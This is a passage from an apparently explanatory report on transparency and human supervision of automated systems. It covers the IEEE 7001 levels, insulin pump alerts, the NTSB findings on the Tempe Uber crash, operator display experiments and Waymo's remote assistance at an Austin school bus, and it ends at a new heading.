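It is less certain whether designers can apply the levels. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them, showing each interviewee one level and one scenario from the draft's appendices. Four thought the level appropriate, eleven thought it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven rejected it. A software engineer with 30 years' experience could not tell whether he had provided "accessible information", because the level did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know. Another interviewee objected that a rejected loan applicant needs to know what to do next as well as how the system works. Most interviewees worked in France, many in small companies, and the scenarios concerned loans and video moderation, so the result may not apply to aircraft or medical devices. The engineer's complaint does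 apply there, because an assessor cannot judge whether information is accessible without the list of decisions that the four steps produce.

Testing whether a feature is present also does not show how good it is. Winikoff and colleagues looked at the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, which gives clinicians, its end users, interactive general information and lets them ask "why?" and "what if?". The example does not cover the system's confidence, contrastive explanations (which answer "why this action and not that one?"), or faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. When Winikoff and colleagues applied their own scoresheet to ChatGPT as a travel adviser, it answered many kinds of question, but they found no information on any steps taken to make the answers match its real reasons. Most robots in 2021 could not offer a "why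 did you do that?" function, but a language model can now supply plausible answers on demand, so the presence of the function proves much less than it did.

### When people want an explanation

Research on driverless cars shows that designers often don't decide who an explanation is for. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, reviewed 135 papers on the subject from a search covering 2018 to 2023. Only 67 named the intended recipient. Of these, 32 concerned drivers, 8 passengers, 7 both, 16 pedestrians and 4 other vehicles. Most of the rest seemed to address engineers studying their own models. Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, list eleven kinds of people who may need explanations from such a car, including technicians, accident investigators and insurers. The 67 papers named none of these three, nor the staff who assist vehicles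 remotely.

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, citing a 2020 study by Shen and colleagues, report that people tend to want an explanation after a near-crash or in an emergency, and less often during ordinary driving. But what people want can differ from what would help them decide. A driver on a quiet road may feel no need for an explanation, even though there is still time to learn that the system does not recognise stationary vehicles. In an emergency, the driver may badly want an explanation but have no time to take it in.

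In a separate user study, Omeiza and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation in safety-critical driving scenarios. Each group of participants received either a description of the car's action alone, the cause of the action, a contrastive "why not" explanation, or an account of what would have happened under other conditions. The researchers measured how well each group performed a task that depended on understanding the car. The "why not" group did best in every type of event except near misses, and was the only group whose positive comments about trust increased after the experience. The kind of explanation made the most difference in collisions and emergencies. The task results are better evidence for safety than the comments about trust, because a person can trust a car more without understanding it any better.

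The need for explanation also depends on the level of automation. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues suggest it may be greatest at the intermediate levels, where a driver supervises the car without being fully engaged in driving. If a takeover request gives no context, the driver may resume control without understanding the situation and drive worse as a result. At the highest levels, explanations help passengers' comfort and trust more than their safety, since passengers have little to decide.

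A remote operator of the same car may have a lot to decide. Omeiza and Kunze propose that a vehicle continuously send its control centre an estimate of its position error, with an alarm when the error exceeds a set margin so that staff can have the vehicle park. The alarm supports that one decision, and the passenger does not need the error estimate.

### An insulin pump that stops

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can lower a person's blood glucose until they pass out, and too little over several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

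Suppose a patient is asleep at 3:10 a.m. and the glucose sensor reads 85 milligrams per decilitre and falling. The software predicts that the reading will drop below 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, within half an hour, so it suspends insulin delivery. This may be right, but lying on the sensor can also cause a falsely low reading, and then the pause will let a normal glucose level climb. A finger-prick test would show whether the reading is correct, but only the patient or someone in the house can do one.

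Four people or organisations have duties here, and their decisions differ enough that no single report could serve them all.

| Who | Decision | Facts it depends on | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | Whether to test, take sugar or restart insulin | That insulin has stopped, the latest reading and its direction, any doubt about the sensor, when delivery will resume | At once if glucose is low, the sensor is doubtful or the pause runs long; otherwise on waking | An alarm with one short instruction, and a plain history on the screen |
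| **Clinician** | Whether to change the settings or retrain the patient | How often pauses occur, glucose before and after them, meals, doses and finger-prick results | At the next appointment, or sooner after a severe low | A one-page summary with charts and the details behind it |
| **Manufacturer** | Whether to correct the sensor, software or instructions | Raw sensor signal, prediction, software version, pump commands, alarms and the patient's responses | Within days of a serious event, and continuously for trends across patients | A time-stamped log that software can search |
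| **Regulator** | Whether the product may stay on sale, and on what conditions | Number and severity of wrong suspensions, number of users, cause and proposed correction | Before approval, and by the legal deadline after a serious event | A safety case with test results, then incident reports |

The patient's row includes a choice about whether to sound an alarm. If pausing insulin will probably be enough to stop the fall in glucose, and the sensor signal is good, waking the patient makes them no safer that night, and people learn to ignore alarms after repeated needless ones. The patient still needs a record in the morning, because several hours without insulin may explain a high reading at breakfast.

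Now suppose that the signal is poor, and that the pump wakes the patient with a line its engineers wrote for themselves:

"SUSPEND: G+30 = 64 < 70; basal 0.00 U/h; SQI 0.58"

An engineer can tell from this message that the software forecast a glucose level of 64 in 30 minutes, compared it with the threshold of 70 and cut the background insulin to zero. The engineer would also suspect the sensor, because the signal quality index was only 0.58 out of 1. The patient may take 64 for the current reading and eat sugar that they do not need. The possibility that the sensor is wrong should change the patient's decision, but the message shows it only through an abbreviation that the patient may not understand.

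A message for the patient might be "Insulin paused. Sensor may be wrong. Test your blood now," followed by what to do if the result is low or normal. This message would be nearly useless to the engineer, who could not reconstruct the forecast from it. The software can produce a message for each of them from the same record, if somebody has decided in advance who will read each one.

The insulin case also shows why assessors who score by stakeholder group need separate scores for the patient and the clinician. If they treat the clinician as the end user, as the standard's diagnosis example does, a pump with an excellent clinic report could score well while the patient gets the line of code. Brown and Yamoah similarly complain that research on medical AI centres on clinicians.

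### When needs conflict

The shortest useful message omits most of what an investigator would want, but that is not always a loss. Schor and colleagues cite research by Kizilcec showing that too much information can erode trust in an algorithmic interface. Explanations can also create too much trust, and Winfield and colleagues cite evidence that they made people over-confident in a model. Winikoff and colleagues favour interactive explanations, which start with a partial answer and let the person ask for more. This works for a clinician at a desk, but a patient at 3 a.m. or a driver with one second left may see only the first answer. The designer therefore has to include in that answer the fact that changes the decision and any serious doubt about it.

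The working group behind IEEE 7001 also disagreed about whether to supply raw records or explanations. A complete log can be incomprehensible, while an explanation is the system's interpretation of events and may introduce errors or bias. Investigators can get both and check the explanation against the log, but most users cannot.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with disclosure, because the most informative record is often the most personal. The teddy bear's explanations might reveal things about the child who owns it. The cleaning robot's maker avoids the problem by keeping personal data out of the log. An insulin log would be worthless without the patient's glucose readings, so the remedy there is to limit who sees what. The clinician needs the patient's name, the manufacturer can usually use a code instead, and the regulator mostly needs totals until a serious event, when it needs the details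 of the individual case. Another of the standard's medical examples uses encryption and restricts patient information to a fixed list of healthcare providers. Winfield and colleagues want a formal ethical risk assessment to guide such choices, which would at least record a reason for each restriction.

Companies have their own reasons for withholding information. Secrecy about how a system works is often a first line of defence against attackers, and publishing how a pump accepts commands could help someone interfere with it. A manufacturer can disclose which kinds of protection it uses and show the details only to a certifier, in confidence. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information that bears on safety, and a company may invoke it for facts that are merely awkward. Critics suspect this when driverless-car firms refuse to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Winikoff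 and colleagues note that developers may be reluctant to be open when doing so would expose a weakness in the system.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes a decision framework called TRACE that could partly address the problem of trade secrets. It links each of a robot's decisions to the sensor inputs behind it and keeps the result as an audit trail. Outside reviewers could check the logged decisions against the safety specification without seeing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. This would help a regulator decide whether the robot followed its rules, as long as someone independent has confirmed that the log is complete. It would help an investigator less. If a robot braked late because it had classified a pedestrian as a shadow, the trail could reveal the error, but explaining it would probably still require access to the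 model or to the people who trained it.

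## Showing a supervising operator what the system sees and intends

Designers of a display for the supervisor of a moving vehicle must decide in advance what to keep in view, when to interrupt and what to leave out. Uber made several of these decisions badly in its test cars in Arizona, and investigators later reconstructed the consequences to a fraction of a second.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but during tests an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much like a Level 2 driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's record of the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental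 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the table, "lidar" refers to a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **6.0** | Driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| **5.6** | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Receives no message |
| **5.2** | Lidar detects an "other" object, which the software treats as stationary | Receives no message |
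| **4.2 to 2.7** | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Receives no message |
| **2.6** | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and then expects it to continue along the next lane | Receives no message |
| **1.5** | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Receives no message |
| **1.2** | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Receives no message; looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
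| **0.2** | The software begins a gradual slowdown | Hears an alert |
| **0.02** | The software disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the failure was largely silent because the software had tracked the woman for more than four seconds without predicting a collision, so it had none to report. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

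The software then paused for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had designed this pause before any very hard braking because false alarms might make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded the alert and started to slow the car gently.

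The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked her view. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

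That seems the right order. The operator did not need the software to tell her that someone was crossing a lit road in front of her. An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late anyway, since she looked up at almost that moment and could not avoid the collision. But Uber had reason to expect inattention. Its occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. About five months before the crash, it had also removed the second employee from each car and given that employee's job of recording unusual events to the person watching the road.

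The message most likely to have helped was a warning to the operator that she was looking away from the road. The car had a camera facing her, but supervisors rarely reviewed its recordings. After the crash, Uber installed a system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. If such a system had alerted her after three seconds, she would have had about three more before the impact.

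### What to show and when to interrupt

The Tempe car had a tablet on the centre console that displayed the route and the car's movement along it. The operator could also use the tablet to tag unusual events. The map showed her where the car was going, but it could not help her judge whether the software had interpreted the road ahead correctly. A designer can choose from four kinds of information to help an operator make that judgement.

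A display can label each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that the software recognises. In Tempe, the woman's label would have kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", a sign of trouble well before the software predicted a collision.

A line on the display can show the car's planned path and where it will stop. In Tempe, until 1.5 seconds before the impact, such a line would have continued past the woman as if she were not in the way.

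A display can show how certain the system is by marking doubtful objects with a fainter outline or a percentage. This works when the software has detected an object but cannot identify it, but not when the software has missed the object entirely, because it then has no estimate whose uncertainty it could display.

**When to interrupt.** An early alert gives the operator more time but is more often false. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked by itself at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

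The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the Volvo system would have performed. It still shows a sensible division of labour, in which the system warns a person while they might be able to respond and acts when they no longer can. Uber later removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where hard braking is less often necessary.

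### The agent transparency model

Operators also supervise software that makes plans, such as a route for a convoy, and may want to know the reasons for a plan as well. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), who worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model for deciding what such software should display. They adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person perceives, understands and expects, to describe the information the software supplies.

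The examples in the table come from a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers.

| Level | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Where the robot is, where it is heading and how much power it has |
| **2** | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it considered | It is choosing its route mainly to save time |
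| **3** | Its prediction of what will happen, the chance of success and any uncertainty | When it expects to arrive and what it will have used up by then |

Unlike Endsley's levels, these don't depend on each other, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, and can read the reasoning when there is time.

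Showing the operator more information also adds to their workload. Every extra item takes effort to read, and an operator who is busy reading may miss something outside. Chen and colleagues expected this problem and proposed to limit it by having the software do calculations that the operator would otherwise do, and by using the size, colour or thickness of a symbol in place of text.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether showing operators more information increases their workload. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several of them. In a study of the squad robot by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot on a display. Each person used four versions of the display, which started with Level 1 information and added reasons, then predictions,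 then uncertainty. Adding predictions helped people understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate what it would do, though only modestly, and reported workload did not rise. Showing uncertainty brought no further benefit.

Two other studies in the review differ on whether showing operators more information slows them down and increases their workload. Helldin and colleagues found that people given information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty classified more targets correctly but took longer and reported more work. Mercado and colleagues found that people using a planning agent to defend a base performed better without taking longer or reporting more work. The tasks differed too much to show which feature of the display explains the different results. A designer therefore has to measure workload and delay on the actual task.

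Low workload is not always a good sign. The review also describes RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates a team of robots for one operator. In earlier experiments, it reduced the operator's perceived workload and improved performance. But when RoboLeader had a high degree of autonomy, people tended to accept its decisions uncritically and might not have noticed a mistake. The operator in Tempe had too little to do for most of the trip, and a display that gave her even less to do would probably not have helped her monitor the system better.

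Trust is an equally awkward measure. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they did not expect transparency to increase trust in general, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. In most later results, however, trust rose with transparency. Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that people in two of the laboratory's projects performed better with more transparent agents and found them more trustworthy. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) offers the explanation that operators valued an imperfect agent that let them see its limits. In three military simulations, people accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones when the agent was more transparent.

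This is good evidence for showing reasons and predictions to someone who has to approve a plan, but it is weaker evidence for showing them to a driver. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that each decision in these tests was "a frozen slice of time" that did not depend on the one before, whereas a driver's situation changes while the driver is reading about it. The agents in the tests could also report their doubts, but a system cannot report doubts about something it has failed to detect.

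### Why a takeover request cannot help in a silent failure

A takeover request works when the software detects that it has reached a limit. The Tempe car alerted its operator this way about 19 minutes before the crash, when the driving software was about to disengage, and she took control within three seconds. Later on the same trip, the software could not warn her of the problem that led to the crash, and she missed it.

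Designers know a fair amount about making takeover requests effective. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis on touch cues in cars, reviews experiments that compared sounds, lights and vibrations. In one, a request that used all three performed best overall and a purely visual one performed worst. Another found that drivers took over more slowly and less well in traffic. Improving the request doesn't help when the system fails without issuing one.

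By comparing a continuous display with the scene outside, an operator can find errors that the software has not recognised. Suppose a car projects a box around every object it has detected, so that the boxes line up with the objects seen through the windshield. If the driver sees a pedestrian without a box, the software has missed that person. If the car also projects its planned path and the path runs through the pedestrian, the car is not going to avoid them.

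The display is useful mainly to a driver who sees a pedestrian but waits, assuming that the car will deal with the hazard. If no box appears around the pedestrian, that driver has a reason to stop waiting. Other drivers who see the pedestrian may brake without needing the display, and it can't help a driver who is looking at a phone. Even an attentive driver has to notice that a box is missing, which is harder than noticing a flashing light.

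### Four displays and six silent failures

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Each driver used one of four displays:

- no added information
- coloured boxes and labels on the objects that the system had detected
- a green line showing the planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping
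- the boxes and the path together

Twelve drivers used each display, six in simulated daylight and six at night. All had experience with driver-assistance systems or said they were familiar with them, and had practised with one silent failure beforehand. Each driver then faced six more, all without warning from the system. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or a parked car pulling out. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. Depending on the display, the box that should have marked the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both.

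The researchers counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal beyond a tenth of its travel. After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the system and how safe they felt. The paper's summary covers 218 of a possible 288 events. Drivers took over in 186 of those 218, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened.

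The table compares each display with no display. The last two columns come from a statistical model of takeover success and use the model's own scale, so they are not percentages. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Display | Self-rated awareness | Trust | Indirect effect on takeover | Direct effect on takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boxes** | Higher by 0.61 | No significant difference | 0.43 (0.17 to 0.69) | 0.01 (−0.68 to 0.70) |
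| **Path** | No significant difference | Higher by 15.5 | 0.33 (0.08 to 0.57) | −0.34 (−1.00 to 0.31) |
| **Both** | No significant difference | Higher by 20.8 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.40) | −0.02 (−0.64 to 0.60) |

Marking detected objects with boxes made drivers feel more aware of the situation. Showing the planned path increased their trust in the system considerably, relative to an average trust score of about 46. Drivers gave these scores just after the system had failed to respond to a hazard, so by the standard Chen and colleagues set in 2014, their trust should have gone down. Showing the boxes and path together produced lower awareness than showing the boxes alone, and the researchers suspect this was too much to take in.

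No display had a significant direct effect, meaning an effect apart from awareness, on whether the driver took over. For the boxes, the direct effect was close to zero. The case for the displays therefore depends on their indirect effect, through awareness. To calculate it for the boxes, Wang and colleagues estimated how much they raised awareness (0.840) and how strongly awareness was associated with a successful takeover (0.512), then multiplied the two to get 0.43. On this reading, the boxes help drivers notice the failure for themselves, and noticing it leads them to act.

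The reading is plausible, but its second step, that greater awareness made drivers react sooner, is weak. The researchers assigned the displays to drivers, so a difference between the groups can reasonably be attributed to the display. But they could not assign awareness, and a careful driver may have both noticed more and reacted sooner whatever was on the windshield. Drivers also rated their awareness after the event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been alert. Brain recordings partly support the ratings, since drivers who reported higher awareness also showed a pattern of activity associated with visual attention.

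The small groups weaken both the positive and the negative findings. The researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so the lack of a significant direct effect is poor evidence that there was none. They call their first set of comparisons exploratory because they tested many relationships in a small sample. The results of the two analyses also differ in places. In the simpler comparison, only the boxes raised awareness significantly, but in the model of takeover success, all three displays did.

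Adding the indirect and direct effects gives a rough total effect of 0.44 for the boxes, 0.19 for the combination and almost exactly zero for the path. These totals are too uncertain to rank the displays, but they give no reason to think that the path alone helped drivers take over. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the path improved responses to silent failures, so whether it helps is still an open question.

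Darkness and hidden hazards had clearer effects than any of the displays. Drivers were less likely to take over at night, and did so about 0.6 seconds later. They took over about a second later when the hazard was hidden at first than when it was visible. The paper's table reports lower awareness at night, which is consistent with the poorer takeovers. The table is a better guide than the paper's discussion, which describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware in the dark.

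### Touch cues and several vehicles

A driver's eyes are busy, so some researchers have tried to convey information through touch. In Pandey's experiment, people played the video game Fruit Ninja while a simulated Level 4 car drove them. Some received vibrations that signalled different road and traffic conditions. They answered more questions about the road correctly than the others, looked up less often and played the game equally well.

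Those answers are stronger evidence than self-ratings, because a person cannot get them right just by feeling confident. Looking up less is harmless in a car that handles its own failures, but it would be dangerous in a Level 2 car. The vibrations can signal only what the system has detected, so a driver who has learned to rely on them may not look up when the system misses something.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. The participants monitored a simulated car in some trials and a drone in others, while up to three other vehicles converged on it. The position of each vibration showed where a vehicle was coming from. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, especially for the drone, where the average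 score rose from 16.0 to 21.5. Reported workload did not rise significantly, but the study had little chance of detecting a small increase.

The experiment was easier than real supervision because a tone announced each hazard, participants had as long as they liked to answer, and they only had to report where the vehicles were. The vest received correct information every time, so the experiment did not test how people would cope with a silent failure. Wang, Xing and colleagues used the same kind of awareness questionnaire as the study of windshield displays, and they cite a comparison which found that its scores reflect confidence more than accurate knowledge.

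Touch can reveal a silent failure if it conveys what the vehicle is doing as well as what it has detected. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers overtake traffic on a simulated two-lane road. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision, and the driver had to correct it. In one mode, the driver and the software both turned the wheel, so the driver could feel where the software was steering. In the other, the software stopped steering as soon as the driver applied a small force, and gradually resumed after the driver had let go for more than a second.

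The more drivers' steering conflicted with the car's, the less they felt the car understood them. They liked gentle forces that matched their intentions and disliked having to fight the wheel. Force is therefore a difficult signal to use, because the push that reveals the car's mistake also resists the driver's correction. The drivers were mostly young people from one university who knew that the automation might fail, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. Until there is better evidence, designers who use steering forces should at least keep them weak enough for any driver to overcome easily.

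No one supervised a fleet in these three studies. In the vest experiment, people monitored one vehicle at a time, and the several approaching vehicles were hazards. The RoboLeader work comes closer, since one person was responsible for a whole convoy. It suggests that software can help an operator manage several vehicles by selecting what needs attention, but that the operator then depends on the software to select well. The operator would not be alerted to a vehicle that failed silently. Remote assistance staff for driverless cars face the same limitation when they wait for a car to request help.

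### Choosing a display and recognising a bad one

Deciding what to show the operator starts with the failures the operator is supposed to catch and the time available for each. A failure that leaves only about a second to respond needs an automatic response, not a display. When there is more time, what to show depends on the operator's task.

| Operator's task | Show | Watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice what the software has missed on the road | Detected objects, marked on the real scene | Clutter, and eyes drawn away from the road |
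| Judge whether the vehicle will avoid a hazard | Planned path and stopping point, after tests with failures | Trust that rises without better takeovers |
| Approve or change a plan with minutes to spare | Goal, main reason, predicted outcome and any doubt that could change the choice | Slower decisions |
| Oversee several vehicles | Which one needs attention and why, with some routine checks of the others | Uncritical acceptance of the software's priorities |

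For a Level 2 car, marking detected objects is the best-supported starting point, though the evidence is weak because it comes from one small simulator study. The car also needs automatic emergency braking that stays on and a monitor that checks whether the driver is watching the road, since a display cannot replace either.

Designers can test whether a display helps people supervise by replaying recorded failures to qualified people who do not know how each one ended. They stop the recording while there is still time to act, and ask what the system has missed and what it will do next. They then repeat the test without the display. If people do no better with the display, or if it looks the same during a failure as in normal driving, it is not helping, even if people rate it highly. They should also include runs in which the system performs well, because a display that makes people intervene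 all the time would pass a test of failures alone.

Flickering labels are distracting, but holding each label steady until the software settles on a new one can hide the software's uncertainty from the operator. In Tempe, that could have replaced a rapidly changing label with a steady but incorrect "vehicle". A better design would keep the box steady but mark the object as unidentified, so that the operator can see that the software has not worked out what is ahead.

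## Asking remote staff for help and answering people at the scene

A display helps only if somebody is looking at it, and nobody continuously watches a driverless taxi or truck. When its software cannot reliably determine what to do, the vehicle can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere provides information or advice but does not steer. Police officers and firefighters who need to communicate with a vehicle in their way often have to go through the same remote staff.

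### How a help request works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven US companies to describe their remote assistance. Their replies are selective, but together they cover every step of a request for help.

The software sends a request when it meets something unusual or ambiguous, but not when it fails without detecting the failure. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of an unusual road closure for Aurora's driverless trucks. Motional, a robotaxi company, described unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point. A Waymo car may send a request even when its software could confidently proceed, because a person might add useful context.

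A Motional car comes to a safe stop, then sends remote staff a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The staff can see what the outside cameras and sensors record, but nothing from the cabin. Waymo's system matches each request with an available agent who has the right certification. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another vehicle.

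The agent therefore lacks the time that Bainbridge's plant operators took to get a feel for the process. A Waymo agent has a few seconds to understand a street, perhaps in a city they have never visited, and knows little about it beyond what the car sends.

Remote staff may reply by answering a question, approving the car's plan or suggesting a path. As a last resort, Tesla also allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), starting from a standstill. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but told Markey it had never used the tool outside training.

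The vehicle then checks the reply against what its own sensors detect. A Motional car will not follow an approved path if an object is in the way. Waymo has published a video in which a car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested route. The company wrote that it tests this ability to refuse suggestions with every software release.

If nobody replies, the vehicle still has to do something safe. An Aurora truck might pull off the freeway. A Motional car that loses its connection moves to a safe position and stops, and the company may send someone out to it. Waymo's software keeps making its own decisions while it waits and, according to Waymo's letter, resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. Many requests are therefore precautions, which cause few problems on an ordinary day.

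### The exchange in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The sequence that followed comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

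1. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The stopped Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind did the same.

There was no crash, but Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and remain stopped. The Waymo had stopped, and it would have obeyed the law without anyone's help if it had waited until the arms folded in.

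The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain the agent's answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board was still investigating in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That month NHTSA began reviewing whether a Waymo recall had corrected a wider series of school-bus violations.

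All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's summary of their answers, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. It asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture, and why the car followed unsafe guidance.

The agent's licence and the connection are unlikely explanations. Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence from the place where they work, and this agent worked in Michigan. The car was standing still, and half of all messages between Waymo's cars and its US centres arrive within about 150 milliseconds. The stop arms had been out since before the car asked about them, so only an abnormal delay could have hidden them.

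The more serious problem is that the car acted on the agent's answer. The check that the companies describe compares a proposed movement with the objects around the vehicle. Waymo promises in its letter that the software will "refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", but the agent in Austin supplied a fact instead of a path, and the lane past the bus may well have been empty, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. To reject the answer, the software would have needed to give its own reading of the signals more weight than the agent's, even though it had sent the question because a second view might help.

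The companies' assurance may therefore be accurate about collisions and still give no protection against a wrong fact. This matters at a stopped school bus, where drivers have to wait because a child may run out too suddenly for anyone to brake. An empty lane there does not show that it is safe to go.

The case also weakens the companies' distinction between advice and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo replies that its software decides whether to use the information. In Austin, the software apparently did use the agent's answer, so a person hundreds of miles away had a large share in deciding whether the car moved. An accurate account of responsibility should include that person, the people who trained them and whoever wrote the question.

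### Asking a better question

The Austin question combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that the signals were off or that the agent could not see any signals. The question also left out what the car would do with the answer. A clearer version might be "School bus ahead. Are red lights flashing or a stop arm out?" The choices could be "yes", "no" and "can't tell", with a note that "no" will send the car past the bus. The NTSB has not reported which choices the agent had.

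It has not published the images either. A strobing light can look off in a still picture taken between flashes, so the agent should get several seconds of video and a close view of the side of the bus. Other traffic can also mislead the agent. Four vehicles had apparently passed the bus by the time the agent answered, and an agent who saw them might have taken this as a sign that the signals were off.

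It is less clear whether the agent should see the software's own estimate. An estimate that the stop arm is probably out would prompt the agent to look more closely, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestion, as the RoboLeader experiments found. A reasonable compromise is to get the agent's answer first and then compare it with the estimate. If they conflict, the system can keep the car where it is and ask someone else.

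Managers also influence agents' answers through what they measure. Motional evaluates its agents partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Speed is worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether an answer was right. A company could mix in recorded requests with known answers to find out how often its agents are wrong, and about what. It also has to keep a record of what the agents saw. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, does not keep the raw data it streams to an agent, but it records the agents' screens, so a reviewer can still check an answer against what the agent saw.

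These invented figures illustrate how much a second check adds. Suppose a car meets 1,000 buses whose signals it cannot read clearly. The signals are active on 800 and off on 200, and agents misjudge them one time in 50.

- On the 800 buses with active signals, the agent wrongly answers "no" 16 times.
- On the 200 buses with their signals off, the agent correctly answers "no" 196 times.
- Of the 212 "no" answers, 16 are wrong, or about 1 in 13.

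So an agent who is right 98 percent of the time could still send the car past a loading bus once in every 13 times it goes. If a second agent must also answer "no", and makes mistakes independently, the error rate falls to about 1 in 600. But two people looking at the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake, so the second agent should also see another camera view or later video. A second check also doubles the work, which is a reason to require it only for replies that release a car from a safe position.

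A vehicle also needs a default for when it gets no answer or a doubtful one. At a stopped school bus, it should stay put, because moving off could kill a child, while waiting only causes a delay. Waymo's software previously gave too much weight to the delay. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that cars moved off because the software determined that they were impeding the bus. If a broken stop arm keeps a car waiting for several minutes, the software should contact a more senior agent instead of letting the car go.

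The same default would be wrong at a dark traffic light or across the entrance to a fire station, where a stationary car can itself cause harm. Designers therefore have to choose each default based on both the question and where the car will wait.

### The San Francisco blackout

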